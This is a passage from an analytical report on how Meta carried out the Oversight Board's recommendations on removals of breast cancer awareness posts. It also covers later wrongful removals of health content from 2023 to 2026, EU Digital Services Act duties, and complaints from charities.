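Recommendation 8 was the easiest to carry out, and Facebook did so within a month of the ruling. The long version of Instagram's Community Guidelines now allowed photographs in "health-related situations (for example, post-mastectomy, breast cancer awareness or gender confirmation surgery)", as well as in the context of childbirth and acts of protest. A user who received the same notice and checked the Guidelines would now have found the exception.

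Recommendation 7 concerned the short version, which told people not to post nudity. Meta did not track this request for almost two years. In November 2022, it explained that it had assumed the change to the long version covered both, until the Board pointed out that it counted the request separately. The assumption was convenient but weak, since the Board had asked Meta to change the short version because it mentioned no exceptions.

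Recommendation 9, about which rulebook prevailed, took the longest. In July 2021 Facebook said it was building more comprehensive Guidelines, and in November Meta was still planning them. The Board repeated the request in several later cases and once asked Meta to finish within 90 days. The Board noted in a subsequent decision that Meta had said it would carry out the recommendation fully but could not commit to the deadline.

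By late 2022 Meta had settled on a simpler solution, merging the two rulebooks. It had hoped to do this by the end of the year but postponed it because of urgent regulatory compliance work. It merged them on 12 November 2024, nearly four years after the ruling. Meta's *One Set of Community Standards* (2024) announced that the Community Standards would be the only rules for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads.

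The single rulebook is better than what the Board asked for, because it leaves no conflict to resolve and no separate short version to correct. Meta called it "a small change" on the grounds that the rules had been the same all along. That may be true of the rules it enforced, but until 2021 the rules it showed Instagram users did not mention breast cancer awareness.

### Appeals to a human

Facebook responded in February 2021 that it already largely did what Recommendation 4 asked. It wrote that human reviewers typically handled most appeals, and that a reviewer would look at any appeal against a nudity removal except where there were "capacity constraints related to COVID-19".

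The Board wanted users to be able to count on human review, but Facebook offered it only when enough reviewers were available. The Brazilian user appealed during the pandemic, when reviewers were scarce, so this policy would not have guaranteed that a person looked at the picture.

In July 2021 Facebook widened the exception slightly to cover capacity constraints "such as those related to COVID-19", which would include any other shortage of reviewers. Facebook also said that automation normally helped decide which appeals reviewers should see first, but that when capacity was short it could also determine which ones to "close without further review".

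Software could therefore remove a post and then close the appeal. Facebook did not say what information the software used to choose which appeals to close. If it relied on the original nudity score, it would tend to close appeals over the posts with the highest scores, so a high-scoring mistake like the one in this case would be among the least likely to reach a person. A separate model trained on past successful appeals would be much less likely to repeat the error.

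Facebook labelled the request "Implemented fully" and promised no further updates. The Board rates it as declined after a feasibility assessment, which describes the same practice more accurately because Facebook did not agree to change anything. In another early case, about a post from India, the Board asked Facebook to restore human review and appeals to their pre-pandemic levels as soon as possible. Meta classified this as work it already did but, according to the Board, published nothing to demonstrate it.

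In November 2022 Meta described designs that would let users argue in an appeal that their post fell under a policy exception, but it had not yet validated them. This would suit cancer awareness posts, since a reviewer who sees thousands of nude pictures could easily miss the purpose of one.

The Oversight Board returned to the subject in May 2025, when it overturned the removal of 15 breast cancer awareness posts. Meta had not recognised these mistakes until the Board intervened, and the Board argued that this showed adopting Recommendation 4 might improve accuracy. But the Board did not report whether reviewers had looked at the users' appeals, which leaves a gap in its argument. A guaranteed human appeal might well have saved the posts if nobody had looked, but if reviewers had upheld the removals, they needed better training or clearer instructions from Meta.

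### The internal audit

Facebook never responded separately to Recommendation 5, which called for a continuous audit of a sample of automated removals. During 2021 the company merged it into Recommendation 1, and when Meta marked the classifier work complete that November, it closed the audit recommendation too.

The request for a better classifier was different from the request for an audit. A new classifier may reduce mistakes, while an audit would measure how many remain, including the new classifier's own. Because Meta treated the classifier as a substitute for the audit, it made no public commitment to check whether its fix had worked.

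Meta evidently thought this kind of audit was possible. In January 2023, responding to a case about a drill rap song, it said it was working on regularly re-reviewing a random sample of requests from governments to check that its original reviews had been accurate. The Board had wanted nearly the same procedure for automated removals, a much larger group of decisions.

Meta also has a programme called High Impact False Positive Override, which reviews some removals a second time to catch mistakes, and it reported expanding the programme's capacity in early 2023. The programme can restore individual posts, but as its name suggests, it concentrates on high-impact mistakes, so its results could not be used to estimate how often the software is wrong about ordinary users' posts.

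Meta may audit its classifiers privately. Facebook said it typically launched automated removals only when they were at least as accurate as human reviewers, which implies that it measured their accuracy at launch. The company has not said that it still measures accuracy for nudity removals, or that it reverses the mistakes it finds.

The Board's assessments of the audit request are inconsistent. Its tables list the audit among the requests that Meta reported implementing, or described as existing work, without publishing proof. But in the 2025 decision, the Board wrote that Meta "did not address this recommendation" and had not engaged with the proposed procedure. The 2025 wording fits the record better, so the Board's rating for recommendations that Meta "omitted, declined or reframed" would have been more suitable in the tables.

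### Figures on automated removals

Meta has repeatedly postponed work on Recommendation 6, which asked it to publish the number of automated removals and the share later reversed, but it has never refused the recommendation.

In 2021 the company said it was looking for suitable measures of accuracy and had other priorities, including an external audit of its enforcement report. In 2022 it was working on what it called "data readiness", which meant agreeing on how to count and filling gaps in its records. It aimed to finish by the end of 2023 but missed that date.

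The main difficulty was again removals that involve both people and software. If a reviewer removes one picture and software then removes 10,000 copies, Meta could count one human decision and 10,000 automated ones, or 10,001 human ones. The choice could greatly change the totals, and it would also affect the error rate, since one mistake by a reviewer could be counted as 10,001.

However, Meta could report copies as a third category. Even without one, the Brazilian post would not have been hard to classify, because Facebook told the Board that automated systems alone had detected and removed it.

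The notices weaken Meta's explanation further. In February 2023, Meta announced that Facebook users worldwide could now see whether automation or human review had removed their posts. In the same update, it wrote that it was still discussing how to count the two kinds of removal. Reliable statistics require more than the notices do, particularly a record of what happened on appeal, but to send the notices Meta must already have had some way of sorting removals.

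By February 2025 Meta had changed its commitment from "assessing feasibility" to "implementing in part" and classed the work as long term, with the next update due in the third quarter of 2025. It was compiling an overview of enforcement data, including accuracy indicators for the adult nudity rule, to share confidentially with the Board. The overview could help the Board choose cases and test Meta's claims, but it would not satisfy a request for public reporting because outside researchers could not examine the numbers.

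Meta pointed to its regular enforcement reports and the reports it publishes under European law as sources of public data. The regular reports include the proactive rate, which does not separate automated removal from automated detection.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023, and it makes several of the Board's requests legal duties. Article 17 requires a platform that removes a post to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule, explain why the post breaks it, and disclose whether automation was used to detect the post or make the decision. These requirements cover most of Recommendations 2 and 3.

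Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Unlike Meta's own policy, the article contains no exception for a shortage of reviewers. But supervision is a looser term than review and does not clearly guarantee that a person will look at each picture.

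The Act also requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which is close to Recommendation 6. It requires independent audits of the largest platforms' compliance, but not the continuous check on a sample of removals that the Board called for.

Users in Brazil have no rights under the Act, but they may benefit indirectly, because a company that has built a notice for Europe can easily use it elsewhere. Meta acknowledged that regulation was part of its motive, describing the policy notices of 2022 as part of its work to comply with "global regulations" and the automation notices as consistent with its compliance requirements. The Board deserves some credit for these changes, but it is hard to say how much, because it made the requests well before the Act became law and Meta completed most of the work as the legal deadline approached.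 Regulation did not help with every request, since compliance work delayed the merger of the rulebooks.

The legal right to complain has not prevented all such errors. Several of the 15 users in the Board's 2025 decision were in EU countries and posted in October and November 2024, when Article 20 already applied.

### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced a broad reduction in automated enforcement. It would focus its automated systems on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. It would also raise the confidence threshold for automated removals.

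The announcement did not specify how Meta would treat adult nudity. If the company counts nudity as less severe, its software should now proactively remove fewer cancer awareness posts. A higher removal threshold would also leave some of these posts up, but not those with near-certain classifier scores.

Meta's notification figures offer a little indirect evidence. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, removals eligible for a notice fell by about 28% on Facebook, from over 1.1 billion to over 790 million, and rose by about 5% on Instagram, from 161 million to 169 million. These totals cover all of Meta's rules and include removals by reviewers, so they could hide a large rise or fall in nudity removals. But they suggest that the new approach did not reduce Instagram's total removals in its first three months.

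### The Board's ratings

The Oversight Board rates how fully Meta replied to each recommendation and how far Meta implemented it. Two of the Board's undated tables agree on implementation for all nine recommendations but differ on the replies. The Board rates Meta's reply on specific reasons "not comprehensive" in one table and "comprehensive" in the other. Both tables still list Recommendations 7 and 9 as in progress, so those ratings probably predate the merger of the rulebooks.

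The ratings also affect the Board's claims about its influence. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts "implementation or progress" on 74% of its more than 300 recommendations. If that figure includes every rating except those for refused or omitted requests, it would cover eight of the nine recommendations from this case, including the one for an audit, which the Board itself says Meta did not address.

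| No. | Request | Meta's answer | Board's rating of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Name the specific rule | Names the policy, but not the rule within it; closed in November 2022 | Partly implemented, with published proof |
| 3 | Tell users about automation | Notices on Facebook worldwide by February 2023, with Instagram to follow | Reported by Meta without published proof |
| 4 | Allow appeals to a human | Reviewers already handle nudity appeals unless capacity is short | Declined |
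| 5 | Audit a sample of automated removals | Merged into Recommendation 1 and closed in November 2021 | Reported by Meta without published proof; "did not address", according to the 2025 decision |
| 6 | Publish automated removals and reversals | Long-term work; confidential overview for the Board in preparation in February 2025 | Progress reported |
| 7 | Correct Instagram's short rules | Untracked until November 2022; one rulebook since November 2024 | Progress reported |
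| 8 | Correct Instagram's long rules | Revised by February 2021 | Implemented, with published proof |
| 9 | State which rulebook prevails | One rulebook since November 2024 | Progress reported |

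## Later removals of cancer awareness posts, 2023 to 2026

Meta continued to remove health posts by mistake after it changed its classifiers in 2021. The Oversight Board ruled on 19 of these posts in four decisions between 2023 and 2025. All four were summary decisions, so Meta had already admitted that the rules allowed the posts.

### Old posts removed years later

In April 2014 a Facebook user in Spain posted an animated video that showed a naked breast and explained how to check for breast cancer every month and when to see a doctor. Nine years later Meta removed the video, which had fewer than 500 views, under its adult nudity rule. Meta restored it after the Oversight Board asked about it, and the Board overturned the removal on 18 December 2023.

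The rule, as the Oversight Board quoted it, banned "imagery of real nude adults" with uncovered female nipples. An animated breast does not obviously belong to a real adult, so the video arguably did not need the exception for breast cancer awareness. The Board relied on the exception without discussing this point.

The other old post, a British one from April 2019, contained infographics that used drawings to explain how to check the testicles for lumps and changes in size. The man who shared it on Facebook, a cancer survivor, wanted to encourage men to examine themselves regularly. Meta removed the post five years later, and the Oversight Board overturned the removal in 2025.

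The Spanish user complained to the Board that "if they were male breasts, nothing would have happened". She was right that the rule treats male and female nipples differently, but the British case shows that posts about men's health can be removed too, because the rule also restricts pictures of genitals, with a similar exception for medical awareness.

The Board wrote that it was unclear why Meta had removed either post so late, and it did not say whether software or a person had removed them. An updated classifier may have checked old posts, another user may have reported them, or software may have matched them to copies that a reviewer had removed elsewhere. The British user mentioned Facebook Memories, a feature that shows people their old posts. If he shared the infographics again in 2024, that could have triggered a new check, but the Board's account is ambiguous on this point and dates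 the post to 2019.

Both posts had stayed up through years of earlier enforcement, so their removals were new mistakes. Enforcement became worse for these two posts after 2021, but that is weak evidence about the average post, since a change that corrects thousands of decisions can still introduce a few new errors.

### The ovulation posts

The Board described two posts from March 2023 in slightly more detail. One was a comment in a Facebook group for women in Pakistan with reproductive health conditions. It included a photograph of four types of cervical mucus, with overlaid text explaining what each meant for fertility. The other was an Instagram video from Argentina that showed vaginal discharge on a person's fingers, with a Spanish caption on how to recognise ovulation. Meta removed both under the part of the adult nudity rule that covers sexual activity and its by-products, despite an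 exception for health.

The Oversight Board recorded that Meta's automated systems had reported each post once, but it did not say whether software or a reviewer then decided to remove it. The Instagram video had more than 25,000 views. The Facebook comment had none, so it is unlikely that anyone else reported it.

Both users posted more than a year after Meta had changed its software to send more health posts to reviewers instead of deleting them. If the software sent these two posts to review, the reviewers made the mistake. However, Meta had designed the improvements mainly to recognise breast cancer posts, so they may have been little help with pictures of cervical mucus.

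### The fifteen posts of October and November 2024

The largest group of admitted mistakes came from the Pink October awareness campaign. In October and November 2024, 15 users posted about breast cancer for the campaign, and Meta removed all the posts under the adult nudity rule. The users came from Belgium, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Guyana, Italy, Japan, Portugal and the United States. Nine of the posts were on Instagram and six on Facebook.

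All 15 users appealed to the Oversight Board. Meta restored the posts after the Board brought them to the company's attention. The Board's decision, published on 15 May 2025, did not give the dates of the removals.

| Posts | What they contained | Meta's reason for restoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Six | Illustrations of breast cancer symptoms with visible nipples, and advice to examine oneself and see a doctor about anything unusual | The nipples appeared in cartoon images that described and depicted symptoms |
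| Five | Images of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, with positive messages about recovery and cosmetic surgery | The rule allows visible nipples in a mastectomy context |
| Four | Images with visible nipples, and captions about the experiences of the people shown | They were real photographs shared in a medical, educational or awareness-raising context |

The five mastectomy posts fell under the oldest and best-known exception. Even Instagram's rulebook of January 2020 allowed photographs of mastectomy scars. Nipple tattoos are harder for software to distinguish from banned images, because a good one is designed to look like a real nipple. They may be harder for reviewers to judge too, especially if a tattoo artist posts the picture and it looks like an advertisement. The users told the Board that they wanted to share information about "aesthetic services that help cancer survivors heal",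 as well as true stories and symptoms.

These five posts had hashtags such as #breastcancer and #mastectomy, and the four personal accounts had hashtags about Pink October. Software had to transcribe words from the picture to find any sign of a health context in the Brazilian post, but users had typed these hashtags as text. Facebook had announced "keyword-based improvements" in 2021 to help identify such posts. If software removed these nine posts, it probably gave the words too little weight or did not check for them. If reviewers removed them, they overlooked fairly plain evidence that the exception applied.

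### Drawings in place of photographs

The six illustrated posts are the most similar to the Brazilian one. They concerned the same subject and annual campaign and also showed nipples, but they used drawings, while the Brazilian post's 2020 picture contained eight photographs.

Much of the justification for a cautious nudity rule does not apply to drawings. Meta has reason to worry that a photograph may show a child or someone who never agreed to its publication, but a drawing in a guide to symptoms need not expose any real person. The remaining concern, that some viewers are sensitive to nudity, is weaker. Nevertheless, the rule the Board quoted in 2025 covered digital imagery "regardless of whether it looks 'photorealistic'", which is broader than the phrase about real adults that the Board had quoted in the Spanish case.

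One public commenter in the Brazilian case had argued that the user should perhaps have used a diagram. The six removals show that a diagram would not reliably have kept the post up. Drawings can also be less useful than photographs for showing how skin changes look.

The comparison does not show whether Meta's software treats drawings better or worse than photographs. Nobody has published how many posts of each kind stayed up, and Meta changed its classifiers between 2020 and 2024. The Board also did not say whether the six illustrations had titles or labels, so they are not a reliable test of the work on text overlay.

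### Whether software or people made the mistakes

Unlike with the Brazilian post, neither Meta nor the Board stated whether software or a person had removed the 15 posts from 2024. Meta's statement on the case, *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025), reports only that the company removed them "upon initial review", which could mean a classifier's score or a reviewer's judgement. Meta used the same phrase about the Spanish video.

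The Oversight Board accepted that Meta's work on Recommendation 1 had reportedly prevented some errors, but concluded that a commitment to Recommendations 4 and 5, on human appeals and an internal audit, "seems necessary in light of the multiple enforcement errors".

As worded, both recommendations apply only to automated decisions. The Board's conclusion is sensible if a classifier removed the 15 posts, but if reviewers removed some of them, an audit of automated removals would not have sampled those mistakes. An audit that also sampled reviewers' decisions would be useful in either case.

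A more recent case gives some reason to doubt that human review would be enough. In February 2026 an Instagram user posted a video about the side effects of prescription drugs for nausea in pregnancy. She also described receiving fentanyl, a powerful opioid, during labour. According to the Oversight Board's *Prescription drugs in pregnancy and childbirth* (2026), Meta removed the video "following automated detection and multiple human reviews". It also gave her account a strike and temporarily limited its features. She appealed, but another human review upheld the removal. Meta decided that the removal had been an error only after the Board raised the case.

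That case involved the rule on restricted goods, not nudity, and was probably harder to judge than the cancer cases. The rule prohibits people from admitting to personal use of "high-risk drugs", including fentanyl, so a reviewer had to know that Meta made an exception for prescription drugs. A drawing of breast cancer symptoms is much simpler to judge. Human review on appeal would therefore probably correct a larger share of the cancer mistakes, but the pregnancy case shows that several people in succession can get a health post wrong.

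### What the Board's cases can and cannot prove

The four decisions are good evidence that Meta kept making mistakes of this kind after the 2021 changes. Meta agreed with the Board about every post, so the evidence does not depend on a debatable reading of the rules. The mistakes occurred on both Facebook and Instagram, in many countries, and involved photographs, drawings and video. Users normally have to exhaust Meta's own appeals before they can go to the Board, so most or all of these users had presumably objected to Meta first, without success.

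The cases are almost useless for estimating how often Meta makes such mistakes, because the Board selected them from users' appeals and Meta publishes no total for wrongful removals of cancer awareness posts. Suppose Meta wrongly removes 10,000 awareness posts during one campaign. If 1,000 users appeal to Meta, Meta restores 700 of their posts, and one in 20 of the other 300 users appeals to the Board, the Board receives 15 appeals.

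But 15 cases could also come from only 100 wrongful removals. Fifty users might appeal, Meta might restore 20 posts, and half of the remaining 30 users might go to the Board. The Board would receive 15 cases in both scenarios, even though the number of mistakes differs by a factor of 100. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many awareness posts Meta left up.

For the same reason, the 15 cases are consistent with Meta's claim that its changes helped. The Board could easily have found 15 wrongful removals even if Meta had cut the total by 90%. The cases do show that the changes did not solve the problem.

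The larger number of decisions since 2023 is not evidence of a worsening trend, because the Board introduced summary decisions only that year. The distribution by country is equally unreliable, because it depends on where users know about the Board and are willing to appeal. For example, British users appear in four of the six Facebook cases, but this may reflect who appeals more than where Meta makes mistakes.

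The 15 posts also provide no evidence of whether Meta reduced automated enforcement after announcing in January 2025 that it would, because users had posted them before the announcement.

### Reports from charities and patients

In June 2025 more than 190 organisations, company founders, health professionals and campaigners signed an open letter asking social media platforms to stop censoring women's health content. Two campaign groups, CensHERship and The Case For Her, published the letter. Tech.eu's *Stop censoring our bodies* (2025) reported that the signatories objected to the routine flagging and removal of medically accurate, non-sexual posts. Many signatories run companies that sell women's health products, so they have a commercial as well as a medical interest in looser rules.

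In its public comment on the pregnancy case, published by the Oversight Board, CensHERship wrote that 95% of the women's health organisations and individuals it surveyed had had content removed or restricted on social media. The BBC gave a similar figure, 96% of almost 200 respondents, according to *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?* (김, 2026), a Korean news report on the BBC's story. The restrictions included deletion, warning screens and reduced reach.

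These are percentages of people, not posts, so they are compatible with quite a low error rate. If platforms restricted only 1.5% of posts at random, someone who had published 200 posts would have about a 95% chance of having had at least one restricted. People who have had problems with restrictions may also be more likely to answer such a survey, and the figures are not limited to Meta. CensHERship told the Board that wrongful restrictions of women's health posts number "in the millions annually", but did not include the calculation in its comment.

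CensHERship also reported that 53% of respondents censored their own content to avoid restrictions. Even if Meta counted every wrongful removal, the count would not include posts that people never published or published in a vaguer form.

Individual reports give more information about the kinds of mistake that continue. 김 writes that the head of the Eve Appeal, a British charity for gynaecological cancers, said Instagram had removed a drawing of vulval anatomy that the charity had posted to explain vulval cancer. She also said that hashtags such as #vaginalcancer did not appear on Instagram at all. The removal resembles those of the six breast cancer illustrations, but Meta has not admitted a mistake in this case. It did not comment specifically on the charity's case to the BBC, but said that it allowed women's health content and was consulting women's health groups to improve its systems.

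*ADD YOUR NAME*, an open letter to Meta from the British charity Breast Cancer Now, is the most direct evidence that Meta was still deleting or hiding breast cancer posts in 2026. The charity's chief executive, Claire Rowney, wrote that Meta had deleted its posts or hidden them behind a "sensitive content" wall during October 2026, and that the same was happening to the charity's supporters and to other breast cancer charities. Almost 2,000 people had signed the letter by mid-November.

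Breast Cancer Now did not say publicly how many posts were affected, how many Meta had deleted rather than hidden, or whether software was responsible, so its account can't show whether mistakes had become more or less common since 2024. Still, a large charity knows what happened to its own posts, and it complained of restrictions on "a simple illustration showing the signs of breast cancer". Such complaints evidently continued after Meta promised in January 2025 to enforce its less serious rules more lightly.

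The charity asked Meta to meet with it, stop deleting and hiding educational nudity, and lift restrictions on the profiles of people who share it. It did not ask Meta to change the nudity rule, which it acknowledged allows breast awareness posts.

Breast Cancer Now also published a statement from a patient named Sarah. She was diagnosed after noticing her inverted nipple resembled an illustration on one of the charity's posters, and she believed she could have died without the posters. The charity says people find around two-thirds of breast cancers by checking themselves, but fewer than half of women in Britain check regularly.

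In the Brazilian case, one group had proposed warning labels to the Board as an alternative to removal. Warning screens are less severe because readers can still click through to the picture. But Breast Cancer Now wants to reach people who forget to check their breasts or do not think they are at risk, and these people have the least reason to click through.
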